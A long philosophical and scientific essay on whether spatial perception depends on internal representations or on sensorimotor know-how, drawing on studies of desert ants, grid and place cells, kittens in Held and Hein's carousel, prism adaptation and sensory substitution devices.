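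By the tests above, Hubel and Wiesel found detectors. O'Regan and Noë accept that the cortex contains maps carrying information about the visual world, and deny only that the activity of these maps explains the experience of seeing. Niebur's evidence that brain activity varies systematically with the scene is therefore consistent with their position.

Niebur also describes a lump of modelling clay that hidden motors move unpredictably in someone's hands. The person has no mastery of its movements but surely feels it. O'Regan and Noë reply that many dependencies still hold, since the feeling would stop if the person let go. They add that it might be very hard to feel the lump's *shape* without exploring it. If they are right, the example shows that people can feel something without being able to predict its movements, but leaves open how much of its spatial form they can perceive.

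*Re-presenting the case for representation* (2001), another of the commentaries, argues that the sensorimotor theory itself requires the brain to retain visual input and compare it with later input. The point is strong for space, because an agent can't notice that a movement has restored its old input unless it has kept some trace of it. All the simulated agents that look for compensations keep such a trace. But the trace can be brief and doesn't have to describe anything. It could be a row of uninterpreted numbers that the agent discards after the comparison.

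Mandik (2005), in *Action-Oriented Representation*, argues that motor commands are themselves representations. He imagines a creature that steers towards light by comparing the light on its left and right. If it has only one sensor, it has to swing the sensor from side to side, remember the first reading, and keep track of which side each reading came from. It could keep track of the side through proprioception or by keeping a copy of each motor command. On a common philosophical view, a state represents something if its function is to be *caused by* that thing. Mandik extends this to states whose function is to *cause* something, so a command to swing left represents a movement to the left, and the copy of the command inherits that content.

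Mandik built a Lego robot that worked in this way. In one version, touch sensors signalled when the swinging light sensor had reached either end. In the other, the program ran the motor for a fraction of a second in each direction and relied on the commands it had sent. Both versions drove successfully towards a spot of torchlight, and Mandik concludes that copies of commands are no less representational than sensory feedback. But we would also expect equal success if neither were a representation. The possibility of error supports his conclusion better. If the swinging sensor jammed in the version without touch sensors, the program would still store the next reading as the one from the left, and the robot would steer using a false record of where its sensor had been.

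Mandik's simulated creatures had neural networks that evolved to find food. Those that received copies of their commands did not consistently outperform those that received only the food signal. He suggests that they lacked a memory in which to compare one reading with the next. The robot shows that an agent can work out a direction from one sensor and a record of its commands, but the simulations give no reason to think that evolution would favour this solution.

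In 2014, the neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a fuller representational account, which Lee and Millar describe in detail. It builds on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct a model of the body and its surroundings. In Seth's version, the model also covers movements that the perceiver has not made. When she looks at a tomato, the model encodes what her eyes would receive if she leaned to one side or turned the tomato round. The more of these possibilities the model covers, the more the tomato seems really there. Seth uses the same idea to explain a form of synaesthesia in which written words make people experience colours. He suggests that the colours don't seem to belong to the outside world because the brain's model includes too few predictions about how they would change with movement.

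Seth's model clearly counts as an internal representation. It covers views that the perceiver does not have, it can be wrong, and prediction errors correct it. Because it predicts the results of actions, it also contains a transition model. Silverman accepts that such a model might help to produce perception but doubts that perception could consist of nothing more. People seem to see a uniformly detailed scene, and the brain probably doesn't make equally detailed predictions about all of it, especially at the edges of the visual field. Seth's proposal makes the representational reading a definite hypothesis about the brain, but it doesn't show that a transition model is the only thing that could supply knowledge of sensorimotor dependencies.

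### Arguments for the skill reading

Silverman gives three reasons for identifying sensorimotor knowledge with bodily skill. The first concerns the impression of seeing a richly detailed scene. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that this impression is mistaken, because the brain takes in little detail at a time. Noë holds that it is correct, because a detail's presence in experience consists in the perceiver's ability to access it by moving. Silverman prefers Noë's explanation because it doesn't imply that nearly everyone is wrong about their own experience. This explanation makes skilled movement part of seeing itself, but Silverman admits that perception could consist of both skilled movement and an internal representation of the dependencies.

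His second reason is that the skill reading supports direct realism, the view that perceivers are in contact with objects themselves rather than with inner representations of them. On this reading, skilfully handling or looking around an object is already a way of being in contact with it. This will appeal to people who find direct realism plausible, but it gives others no reason to give up representations.

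The third reason concerns how a brain state could have content, meaning conditions under which it would be true or accurate. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued in 2013 that nobody has explained this. Most attempts start from the fact that brain states vary with things in the world, but a tree's rings also vary with its age without being true or false. Ruth Millikan adds that brains have the biological function of using such relations. Hutto and Myin reply that this makes the relations useful without giving the brain states content. They conclude that theories of perception and action should do without content, and therefore without representations.

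Silverman doesn't go that far. He notes that scientists can define content as a kind of reliable relation, or treat it as a useful fiction, and still explain behaviour well. He thinks neither approach would help explain conscious experience, since defining a brain state as having content doesn't make its connection with experience any less mysterious, and an experience can't consist of a fiction. Bodily skills have the advantage that anyone can observe them.

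All three reasons are about conscious experience, so they have no bearing on the virtual rat or the tray agent. By Silverman's own account, they also leave scientists free to use representations when explaining what a perceiver can discriminate and do. Hutto and Myin's argument applies more widely, but it is about content. It gives us reason to doubt that we should describe an agent's inner states as true or false, but no reason to doubt that an agent might contain a structured inner state that stands in for absent things and goes wrong.

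### Knowing what would happen

Silverman also raises a problem for his own view. Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, whereas a sensorimotor dependency is a fact about how the input *would* change if a movement took place. A change in input isn't something anyone does. So it seems that knowledge of dependencies can be practical or about what would happen, but not both.

If the knowledge is merely practical, it is hard to explain why a tomato looks as if it has a back when the viewer isn't moving around it. Followers of Gibson could say that she perceives possibilities for action, such as picking up the tomato. Silverman objects that people who wear left-right reversing goggles eventually learn to move around normally, yet many report that the scene still looks reversed. He argues that they are using the same possibilities for action as before. If the knowledge is instead about what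 would happen if the viewer moved, the obvious suggestion is that the brain represents it.

Silverman answers that sensorimotor knowledge is the ability to act in a way that is *sensitive* to the dependencies that currently hold. Catching a ball, for example, requires sensitivity to how its image changes as the ball and the catcher move. Silverman regards this sensitivity as itself an ability, one that underlies catching and many other abilities. A system can exercise it without changing what it is doing. O'Regan and Noë's missile makes no correction while its target is centred, and neither does a missile programmed to fly straight whatever its camera receives. Only the first is exercising sensitivity, since it holds its course because the target is centred. Similarly, Silverman says, a person looking at a tomato may be using all her sensorimotor knowledge while she sits still.

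This solves the logical problem, since an ability can be practical and still depend on what would happen. But two missiles flying side by side on the same course differ only in their internal workings. "Sensitivity" describes what those workings achieve, so the answer leaves open whether the guidance system uses a simple link from camera to fins or a model of the target's path.

Silverman accepts this, and he distinguishes what perception *is* from what *enables* it. Riding a bicycle is not a process of internal representation, even if representations in the rider's brain help her stay upright. Similarly, he thinks perception is the exercise of a skill, even if the brain uses models to make that skill possible. The skill reading, as he defends it, could be true of someone whose brain contains many models, so an engineer who wants to know whether a robot can perceive space without a world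 model will need a different argument.

The two readings may also be closer in practice than they sound. Silverman (2015) argues in *Tying the Knot* that people who believe in internal representations can and should accept the sensorimotor theory of conscious experience. He proposes that they replace the word "representation" with "attunement", which he calls a small change to their theories.

### Readiness in place of prediction

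Some sensorimotor theorists also try to remove representations from the underlying mechanism. Silverman cites Thomas Buhrmann, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Xabier Barandiaran, who set out the theory in terms of dynamical systems in 2013. A dynamical description specifies how a set of quantities, such as nervous system activity, body position and sensory input, change together over time. Regularities appear as patterns in how the whole system changes, so the description doesn't have to include a component that stores them. This shows that we can describe sensorimotor dependencies without mentioning representations, but not that the system has none. The tray agent could also be described dynamically, even though it has thousands of stored lists.

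In *To be a proper non-representational theory of perception*, Fultot thinks O'Regan and Noë still allow for representations because they rely on expected changes of input, and a prediction of input is a representation. He replaces prediction with posture. A baseball player prepares his body before moving his arms to catch a ball. The posture anticipates the catch, but Fultot denies that it represents the ball's path or the laws of physics, except perhaps trivially. He suggests that the brain similarly perceives a tomato by settling into a state from which many suitable actions could follow. As evidence that this is possible, he cites work on the motor cortex in which neurons seemed to set up the starting conditions for a movement instead of encoding features such as its speed.

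Fultot adds that the nervous system can enter such a state when the usual stimulus is absent. This helps him explain anticipation, but it also makes his postures more like the internal representations he wants to avoid. A posture can occur before the ball arrives, it guides the catch, and it is the wrong posture if the ball swerves. It therefore passes the three basic tests for an internal representation. It may still fail Lee and Millar's stricter standard, because no part of a crouch has to correspond to any part of the ball's path. Fultot's proposal is a good example of anticipation without a map or a simulation, but it still involves representation if the term is defined broadly.

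In *Perceptual presence enacted*, Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar reply to Seth. They agree that organisms must be sensitive to the statistical regularities in their surroundings, but deny that this requires an inner model. The solar system "acts out" Newton's laws without representing them, and they think much intelligent action is similar. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that animals make mistakes about their surroundings, whereas planets never get Newton's laws wrong.

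Their account of error does better. An organism may mistake a reflection in a pond for a fly and move to catch it. Myin and colleagues call this a misaligned attunement, and further interaction soon corrects it, since the reflection doesn't behave as a fly would. A misalignment can persist if nothing counteracts it, and they explain synaesthetic colours this way, as experiences that nothing in the environment contradicts or supports. So they can explain the same cases as Seth without attributing a false inner description to the organism. But they don't say what changes inside an organism when it becomes attuned. If the change were something like a *φ* function, a supporter of the representational reading would call it a representation of displacement.

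### What a mechanism would contain

Lee and Millar start from the view that scientists explain a phenomenon by finding its mechanism, the organised parts whose operations produce it. On this view, O'Regan and Noë describe what needs explaining, skilled interaction with the world, and scientists then look for the parts that make it possible. However, Seth's proposal, which Lee and Millar consider promising, uses a structured inner model that matches the causes of sensory input. If perceiving a tomato depends on an inner stand-in for it, it becomes harder to maintain that perceiving is a direct relation between the person and the tomato.

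Lee and Millar consider three responses. Sensorimotor theorists could give up the idea that perceiving is a direct relation to objects, but they would lose much of what attracted them to the theory. They could deny that the inner model is really a representation, as followers of Hutto do when they argue that structural similarity gives a state no content. Or they could accept that the machinery of perception includes a representation but deny that the *experience* is one. Lee and Millar prefer the last option. On this view, the representation helps a person interact with the tomato, and the interaction is the experience.

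This is close to Silverman's distinction between what perception is and what enables it, and it makes the theory consistent with internal models. But it doesn't show that every mechanism that fits the theory must contain one. The heart, for example, is a mechanism whose valves don't represent anything. Lee and Millar point out that some versions of predictive processing also do without representations. Their argument depends on which mechanism scientists find, so neither the defenders' definition of perception as interaction nor the critics' demand for a mechanism can settle whether there is an internal model.

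### Places out of sight

Some tasks may be impossible without a representation. In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio suggested that the robots and simple systems often cited against representations had all faced problems in which a signal from the environment could guide behaviour directly. They called other problems "representation-hungry". As Facchin reconstructs their argument in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, some of these problems involve things that are absent, like tomorrow morning's coffee. Others involve things that are abstract, meaning they give off no distinctive signal. The Pope's possessions, for instance, have nothing in common that an eye or ear could detect.

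Clark and Toribio's own example involves macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female can often count on her support in a fight, and other monkeys that saw the grooming avoid fighting the groomer long afterwards. Since the grooming is over by then, something in the other monkeys seems to have kept the information.

Displacement is abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense because the same shift can change the tray agent's light readings in many different ways. Clark and Toribio expected a system with this kind of problem to group varied inputs together and then work with some inner item that stands for what they share, which is a fair description of a *φ* function.

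Silverman agrees that the unseen back of a tomato looks like a representation-hungry case, but he calls the hunger merely "prima facie". A representation could do the job, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could. He borrows Fultot's analogy of a coiled spring, whose stiffness now determines how it will behave later without describing that behaviour. Silverman's disagreement with Clark and Toribio is smaller than it appears. As Facchin notes, they never claimed that representations were indispensable, only that nobody had yet explained such cases without them. The spring analogy suggests what another explanation might look like, but it is far from explaining how a monkey remembers who groomed whom.

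Facchin makes the bolder reply that information about an absent thing is usually still present, contrary to what the challenge assumes. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport and wants to see Milan's cathedral, about 60 kilometres away, for the first time. She can't have a mental map of the route, but signs, metro maps and passers-by can direct her at every stage. Facchin concludes only that the cathedral's absence gives us no reason to suppose that there are representations in her head, not that there are none. That seems right for a city full of signs, but less convincing for a place that only the traveller knows about.

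Remembering where something is also tests the idea that the world serves as an outside memory. The world can store what the cup looks like, but a person who wants to look at it again has to know which way to turn. In his commentary on O'Regan and Noë, the psychologist John Pani raised the related question of how people know that their separate glances all sample a single scene. O'Regan and Noë discuss someone standing with her back to a precipice, who keenly feels that it is there and knows that she could turn to see it, although she doesn't experience seeing it. They thereby grant her knowledge of where the precipice is while her eyes receive nothing from it.

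Suppose a woman puts her keys on a shelf in a large dark hall, then walks four metres east and three north, with nothing to see, hear or touch on the way. Another woman, who left her keys elsewhere, is standing in the same spot. If each can walk back to her own keys, their present surroundings can't explain the difference between them. Each must carry something shaped by where she left her keys.

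This needn't be a map. If the first woman only retraces her steps, a stored sequence of movements would be enough, and Fultot could describe it as a series of postures. But suppose she walks straight back, five metres roughly to the south-west. She has never made that movement before, so she can't simply replay it. One thing that would allow her to do it is a running total of how far east and north she has come from the shelf, which she updates with every step:

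(0, 0) → (4, 0) → (4, 3).

Reversing the total gives the way back, (−4, −3), and its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres. This pair of numbers guides her while the shelf is out of sight, changes with her position relative to the shelf, and will be wrong if she misjudges a stride or if someone moves the keys. It therefore passes all three tests for an internal representation and is a small world model, though it contains no picture of the hall and doesn't predict what she will see or feel. If she could also update the total for imagined steps, she would have a transition model of her position relative to the shelf. Hutto and Myin could still deny that the total has content, but they would have to agree that she needs it, or something with the same function, to take the direct route.

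## What experiments on people and animals show

Desert ants solve the problem of the woman and her keys. A *Cataglyphis* ant leaves its nest on a North African salt flat, wanders for many metres in search of dead insects, and then runs home in a nearly straight line over ground with few landmarks. It takes its direction mainly from the pattern of polarized light in the sky. If an experimenter picks it up as it sets off for home and puts it down somewhere else, it runs in the direction, and for about the distance, that would have taken it home from where it was picked up, then searches for the nest. Biologists call this ability path integration, because the ant seems to add up its movements.

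### Ants on stilts

In an experiment published in 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf changed the length of ants' legs to test how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps, then let them run home along a second channel. Ants with normal legs started searching for the nest after about 10 metres. Those on stilts ran about 15 metres before searching, and those on stumps just under 6. On later trips, when the ants had also walked out to the feeder on their altered legs, both groups searched in about the right place.

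The simplest explanation is that the ant keeps a running total of its steps. If stilts lengthen each stride by half, the number of steps that used to cover 10 metres now covers 15. When the ant walks both ways on stilts, the error cancels out.

This total passes the three tests for an internal representation. The ant uses it while the nest is out of sight, it guides the run home, and putting the ant on stilts makes the total wrong. The ant can't be using the world as an outside memory, because ants with legs of different lengths stopped at different places in the same channel. A sensorimotor theorist can reply that the ant needs no notion of a metre, only an amount of walking still to do, which is close to Poincaré's view that we localize a thing by the movements that would reach it. Both descriptions fit, because a stored amount of walking is both a readiness to move and a record of where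 the nest is.

The ant's running total is a very limited map, though, because it gives the ant's position relative to only one place. Suppose a feeder is six metres east and two north of the nest, and a bush is one metre east and five north. Someone with a map can subtract one position from the other and walk straight from the feeder to the bush, five metres west and three north. To take that route, an ant would have to store a second total and combine the two, and the stilts experiment doesn't show that it can. Biologists still disagree about whether any insect does this.

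### Looking back at a flash

People also keep track of places they can no longer see, at least for a few seconds. In 2003, Pieter Medendorp, Douglas Tweed and Douglas Crawford asked volunteers to look at a distant target while lights flashed at various distances off to the side. The volunteers kept looking at the target as they shifted sideways, then turned their eyes to where the flash had been.

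The correct eye movement depends on how far away the flash was. If a light flashes straight ahead and the viewer then shifts 10 centimetres to the right, a light half a metre away is now about 11 degrees to the left, but one two metres away is only about 3 degrees to the left. The volunteers corrected for this difference, called parallax, almost perfectly, turning their eyes farther for nearer flashes. Based on computer simulations, Medendorp and colleagues proposed that feedback about self-motion updates the remembered positions of objects within an internal map of three-dimensional space.

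The result rules out a memory of the original eye movement alone, because repeating that movement would now miss. It also rules out a fixed correction for the shift, because the size of the miss depends on the distance of the flash. Something in the viewer must combine that distance with the size of the shift. A sensorimotor theorist may prefer to call this a readiness to look, but has to accept that the readiness changes in the way an updated position would. The data don't show that the viewer has a map, though. The viewer has to look back at only one flash, so one running total is enough, as it is for the ant.

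Later work found larger errors. Kim and Harris (2024), in *Updating the remembered position of targets following passive lateral translation*, moved people sideways on a motion platform and simulated the same movement in virtual reality. Even when people did not move, after only five to seven seconds they remembered targets as closer to straight ahead than they had been, and the error was larger for targets farther to the side. When the movement carried a target across the viewer's midline, people overestimated how much its position had changed. These errors are evidence against the claim that the brain stores an accurate copy of the scene, but they are compatible with the more modest claim that it stores positions, since a stored position can be wrong.

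### Place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists have found cells that might hold this kind of information. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described what are now called place cells in the rat hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its enclosure. In 2005, May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many unmarked spots that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Other cells fire when the head points in a certain direction or when the animal is near a wall. All these cells are allocentric, meaning that their activity depends on where the animal is or which way it faces relative to its surroundings.

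A place cell's activity doesn't depend on any particular sense, which suggests that a cell that fires in one corner isn't merely responding to the view from there. *Developmental perspectives on spatial navigation* (Chen, Tan and Wang, 2025) reviews experiments in which rats formed place fields, the regions where these cells fire, from distant sounds alone, from smells without sight or sound, or mainly from touch. Rats' grid cells can also form their pattern without visual input, although darkness disrupts the pattern in mice.

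The cells also appear to be active when the place they stand for is absent. In early 2025, the Moser group reported that the position signalled by grid cells regularly sweeps ahead of the animal. The sweeps happen about ten times a second, alternating between right and left, according to *The Brain's Searchlight* in Norwegian SciTech News. The group found that they reach places the rat has never visited and can't get to. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues showed that place cells can guide behaviour. Their mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked for a reward at one spot. When the experimenters used light to activate the cells that normally fired there, the mice licked even though they were somewhere else.

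Together, these results meet all three tests, and the mice's mistake shows that the activity can be wrong. The findings are strong evidence that rodents have an internal representation of their own position, and the sweeps suggest that it can include positions ahead of the animal. That would make it similar to a transition model, though nobody has shown that rats use the sweeps to predict the result of a particular movement.

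The joint activity of grid cells also has a structure like the one the simulated agents learned. Grid cells belong to modules, groups of cells that share the same spacing and orientation. If a rat walks one full spacing in either of two directions along the lattice, every cell in the module returns to the same point in its cycle. Activity that repeats in two independent directions has the shape of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues found this shape in recordings from rats (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*), and it stayed the same across environments and from waking to sleep. Similarly, the tray agent's *φ* functions stayed the same whatever scene it was in.

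Because the pattern repeats, a module's activity can't distinguish two places that are one spacing apart. Following the activity continuously makes it possible to count the repeats, just as someone who watches a clock continuously can count the days. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity* (2025) describes how to follow the activity around the torus and unroll it into a path. The method reconstructed animals' local paths from a single module, without outside information about their positions. The result was correct up to an affine transformation, like the map produced by Laflaquière and colleagues' simulated arm.

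This shows that the cells carry the information, but the researchers did the unrolling, and the rat may not do anything similar. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, analysed recordings and a simple model and found that rhythms in brain activity play a key role in producing the torus, so its shape reflects the timing of the network's activity as well as where the cells fire.

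A sensorimotor theorist would do better to accept that the cells represent something and argue that they belong to a system for navigation and memory, while seeing where a cup is may depend on something else. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides have very poor memories, but they can still see a cup in front of them and pick it up. Egocentric cells, which respond to the direction and distance of things from the animal's own head or body, may be more relevant to perception. Chen and colleagues list several brain regions that contain egocentric cells but say that nobody has yet charted how these cells develop.

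### Rat pups before they explore

O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the hippocampal map is innate in roughly Immanuel Kant's sense. Animals would need the map to organize their experience of space, so they would not build it from that experience. If so, the cells should work before a young animal has explored anything. Rats are useful for testing this because they are born blind and nearly helpless. Wills, Muessig and Cacucci (2014) collect the dates of their early development in *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*. Pups start to pivot on the spot at about three days old and to crawl at about a week. Their eyes open between days 13 and 15, they walk properly from day 14, and they make their first short trips out of the nest at around day 16.

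In *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats*, Wills, Cacucci and colleagues (2010) recorded brain cells in rat pups as they first began to explore. Head direction cells already behaved as they do in adults, while place cells were present but less precise and less stable. Stable grid cells appeared later, at about 20 days of age. Pups with more experience of the recording box did not have better-developed cells. In *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*, Muessig, Hauser and colleagues (2016) found that from 16 days of age, place cells produced a new pattern of activity in an unfamiliar setting and could return to the old pattern in a familiar one, even when some cues were missing.

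Head direction cells appear even earlier. *Coherence among Head Direction Cells before Eye Opening in Rat Pups* reports them on day 11, several days before the eyes open. Each cell's preferred direction drifted within a session and changed completely between sessions, but the cells drifted together, so two cells that preferred directions a quarter turn apart stayed a quarter turn apart. The pups' brains therefore had a consistent set of directions before they could reliably fix it to the room.

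Touch and smell can provide such a fix. *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit* reports recordings of 1,276 neurons from 21 pups in two boxes, one 62 centimetres across and the other 20. On day 13, before the pups' eyes opened, head direction cells were already much more stable in the small box, where a wall was always close by, than in the large one. Early place cells also seem to depend on walls. *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy Coincides with Grid Cell Maturation* describes 813 place cells from pups. Up to day 21, more of these cells fired most strongly within 10 centimetres of a wall than in older rats. These results fit a sensorimotor account, because the first stable directions and places are those a nearly blind animal can check by contact.

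The strongest evidence for an innate structure is more recent. In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) recorded entorhinal cells in rat pups, up to about 1,000 at once during sleep, according to a seminar notice from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. They found ring-shaped activity, the form expected of head direction cells, by day 9, and the toroidal activity of grid cells by day 10. At that age, the pups' eyes and ears are closed and they can't walk. When the pups started exploring at around day 15, these patterns gradually lined up with external landmarks, and stable grid fields appeared by three weeks. They conclude that spatial representations are "preconfigured" and that experience later anchors them to the world.

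These results show convincingly that a pup can develop the torus without exploring a room, but it may still need other sensorimotor experience. By day 10, pups have twitched, pivoted and crawled, and spent many hours pushing towards the middle of a pile of littermates. Chen and colleagues note that bodily feedback from newborn rodents' twitches triggers bursts of activity in the entorhinal cortex. No experiment has removed all of this experience, and it is hard to see how one could without harming the animal.

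The torus in a sleeping ten-day-old rat also doesn't represent a position yet, because it isn't linked to any place and so can't misrepresent one. The animal can later use this structure to represent positions, much like the concept of a group that Poincaré thought the mind already has. If Guardamagna and colleagues are right, a rat is not a naive agent, and evolution may give it much of what the simulated agents had to work out. That would count against the view that animals learn space by finding compensations, but not against the claim that perceiving consists in know-how, since know-how could be innate.

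Experience still affects how well the system works. Chen and colleagues describe rats raised inside spheres, without straight walls or corners. After two or three months, these rats had fewer grid cells, with weaker patterns, but they caught up after only a week in an ordinary enclosure. *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics* compares five sphere-reared rats with five from ordinary cages and reports that both groups had place cells on their first run along a straight track, though each cell was active over a longer stretch of the track in the sphere-reared rats. Because rats can walk about in a sphere, these experiments tested the effect of being deprived of straight walls, not of movement.

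Wills and colleagues' review also describes pups that seem to use path integration before they have stable grid cells. From day 16, pups on a platform 1.5 metres wide took shorter routes back to their littermates than they had taken on the way out, even in the dark and without sounds or smells from the littermates. Nobody has tested whether this is because path integration over such short distances doesn't need a mature grid or because the torus is already useful before individual cells fire in fixed places.

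### Kittens in a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment is the best-known test of whether animals must move themselves to learn to see space. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit, patterned drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other sat in a gondola that a system of bars moved in step with the first kitten, so both received much the same visual stimulation. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one side and far below the other. The active kittens stepped down onto the shallow side, while the passive kittens seemed not to tell the two sides apart.

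On the sensorimotor reading, the passive kittens saw plenty of visual change but had no chance to learn how it depended on their own steps. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) reports an objection from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks both groups may have seen depth equally well. The passive kittens might just not have learned which leg movements went with what they saw. The cliff test can't show which explanation is right, because it measures what a kitten does with its legs.

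Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a 1988 attempt by Richard Walk and colleagues. Walk suspected that passive kittens were simply bored. His team let some immobile kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Neither group could walk, but both later responded to the drop, while kittens that had received as much light but had nothing to hold their attention did not.

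This is good evidence that kittens don't need to walk to learn about depth. It is weaker evidence that they don't need to move at all, because all of them could turn their heads and eyes. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the toy cars might just have given the kittens a reason to look around and learn how the image changes when their eyes move.

In a follow-up, Hein and colleagues used each kitten as its own control, covering one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten later avoided the drop when it used the eye that had been open while it walked, and failed when it used the other. The failure therefore wasn't due to a general fear of moving or to weak legs. Boredom during the rides could still explain it if each eye's connections have to be trained separately. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the kitten learned a general map of depth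 from one eye and could then use it with both. It had learned something specific to one eye, as one would expect if it had learned sensorimotor dependencies or, as Prinz suggests, a link from that eye to the legs.

Many animals need little or no such practice. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* summarizes tests by Eleanor Gibson and Walk in which chicks, lambs and young goats never crossed to the deep side. When the experimenters put them there, they froze, even on repeated trials. Chicks avoid the drop within a day of hatching. Kittens that had spent their first 27 days in the dark showed no preference for either side at first but caught up after about a week in the light. Whether an animal has to learn about depth therefore seems to depend on the species, and those that walk soon after birth have the least time to learn. Sensorimotor theorists can say that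 evolution gave chicks the know-how they need, but then sensorimotor dependencies explain what chicks know without explaining how they came to know it.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin describe a 2017 version of the carousel in which Alexander Attinger and colleagues put pairs of mice on large balls in front of screens. One mouse's steps controlled both displays. The other mouse saw the same scenes without controlling them, and its visual cortex did not develop normally. But the second mouse could still move its legs, so its steps and its view were constantly mismatched. It might have suffered from the lack of control or from having no regular relation between its steps and its view to learn, and the experiment can't separate the two.

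### Adults in prisms and wheelchairs

Held also tested adults. In one experiment, people looked at their own hand through a prism that shifted the image sideways, then tried to mark the corners of a square. They learned to correct for the shift if they had moved the hand themselves, but not if they had kept it still or an experimenter had moved it. In another, people wearing prisms adapted after walking around but not after riding in a wheelchair, even when they steered it themselves. Held concluded that, to adapt, people have to make the very movements that the prism disrupts.

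These results led Held to think that the nervous system needs its own outgoing commands to learn how its input depends on them. But several later studies found as much adaptation with passive movement, and a few found some with no movement at all. One rival explanation is that people adapt because they see the hand in one place and feel it in another, a conflict that is present whoever moves the hand. By the 1970s, according to Bermejo and colleagues, most researchers had come to think that self-produced movement helps but isn't essential.

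Both views are compatible with this finding. A representationalist can say that active movement provides good data for recalibrating an internal map of the body. Bermejo and colleagues, who favour a sensorimotor view, reply that "active" and "passive" are matters of degree. A person can start a movement without controlling it, or control it without paying attention to its effects. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it makes the sensorimotor theory harder to test, because researchers can find some kind of activity in almost any "passive" volunteer.

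The clearest evidence that a person's own movement affects what they see comes from ambiguous displays. Mark Wexler showed people moving dots that could be seen as more than one arrangement in depth. People saw the same pattern differently depending on whether they had moved their head themselves or had been carried along, and Wexler concluded that the details of the motor command affect spatial vision. This supports Poincaré's emphasis on voluntary movement, but we would equally expect it if the brain used a copy of the command to predict how a stationary scene should shift, as in Grush's emulator.

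Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to remove the usual confounds by giving two people the same movements and sensations. They put 35 pairs of blindfolded volunteers on opposite sides of a box, each person holding a device that vibrated more strongly when an object was near. A wooden bar joined the two devices, so that one person actively slid the bar and the other's hand moved passively with it. On each of 60 trials, both judged which of two objects was wider, one five centimetres across and the other eight. The active group was right 70.8% of the time and the passive group 72.1%, which was not a significant difference.

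This result may not count against the idea that people perceive better when they control their own movements, because several volunteers said afterwards that they had counted how long each vibration lasted. They had solved a spatial task without perceiving width, like Evans's imaginary listener who sorts sounds by which ear they reach first. Correct answers are therefore poor evidence that someone perceives a place, and this problem affects almost every experiment with such devices.

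### Learning to feel a lamp at a distance

Sensory substitution directly tests the sensorimotor account. If perceiving location consists in mastering sensorimotor dependencies, people who master a new set should start to perceive things as located in space. In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turned a camera image into a pattern of touches, and trained users stopped noticing the touches on their skin and began to perceive objects in front of them. Charles Lenay and colleagues simplified the device to the single light cell and vibrator described earlier.

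Lenay (2021), in *Perceiving at a distance*, no longer thinks that the dependencies are enough, and experiments support him. In 1986, William Epstein and colleagues gave blindfolded people a touch device without explaining its purpose. The volunteers learned how their movements changed the sensations and how to control them, but didn't infer that there was an object at a distance. Malika Auvray, Lenay, O'Regan and a colleague found similar results when they repeated the study with sounds in 2005. People's understanding improved significantly only when they could move an obstacle in front of them to interrupt the signal, a strong hint that it had an external source. Joshua Siegle and William Warren used the single light cell again in 2010. Lenay reports that their volunteers perceived the target's distance properly only if they attended to the target and not to their arm movements.

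Lenay adds a theoretical argument. For a lamp at a given distance, a curve on a graph can show the rule linking the arm's angle to the hand's. A blindfolded person could explore that graph with a computer mouse that makes a vibrator buzz whenever the cursor crosses the curve. The person could master exactly the same rule but would feel a flat shape under the cursor, not a lamp across the room. Lenay concludes that nothing in the rule itself makes the experience one of distance.

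The argument works against defining perceived distance by the mathematical form of the rule, and it resembles the problem with Terekhov and O'Regan's sound agent, whose space turned out to be musical pitch. It is less damaging to Evans and Grush. The person with the light cell can point at the lamp or walk up to it, while the person with the mouse can do neither. For Evans and Grush, what each person is ready to do distinguishes perceiving a lamp from perceiving a shape. Lenay himself looks for the missing ingredient in encounters with other perceivers, because one can see someone at a distance without being seen, whereas touch is always mutual. The idea is original, but it has to explain why a lamp seems far away to someone who is alone with it.

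To a representationalist, the failures suggest that successful users fit the new signal into their existing model of space. This would explain why it helps to know that there is a target, and why attention to the target matters more than attention to the arm. A sensorimotor theorist can answer that the uninformed volunteers had little practice, and that people make more useful movements when they know what to look for. Longer training would help to decide between these explanations.

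A belt that signals north comes closer to such a test. In 2005, Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues in Osnabrück described a belt lined with small vibrators, in which the one facing north always buzzes. Turning left makes the buzz travel round the waist to the right, so the belt adds a simple new link between movement and sensation to everyday life. Two of the four people who wore it for six weeks reported a marked change in how they experienced space. Udo Wächter, who wore a belt, told *Wired* in 2007 that he had developed a kind of internal map of the city.

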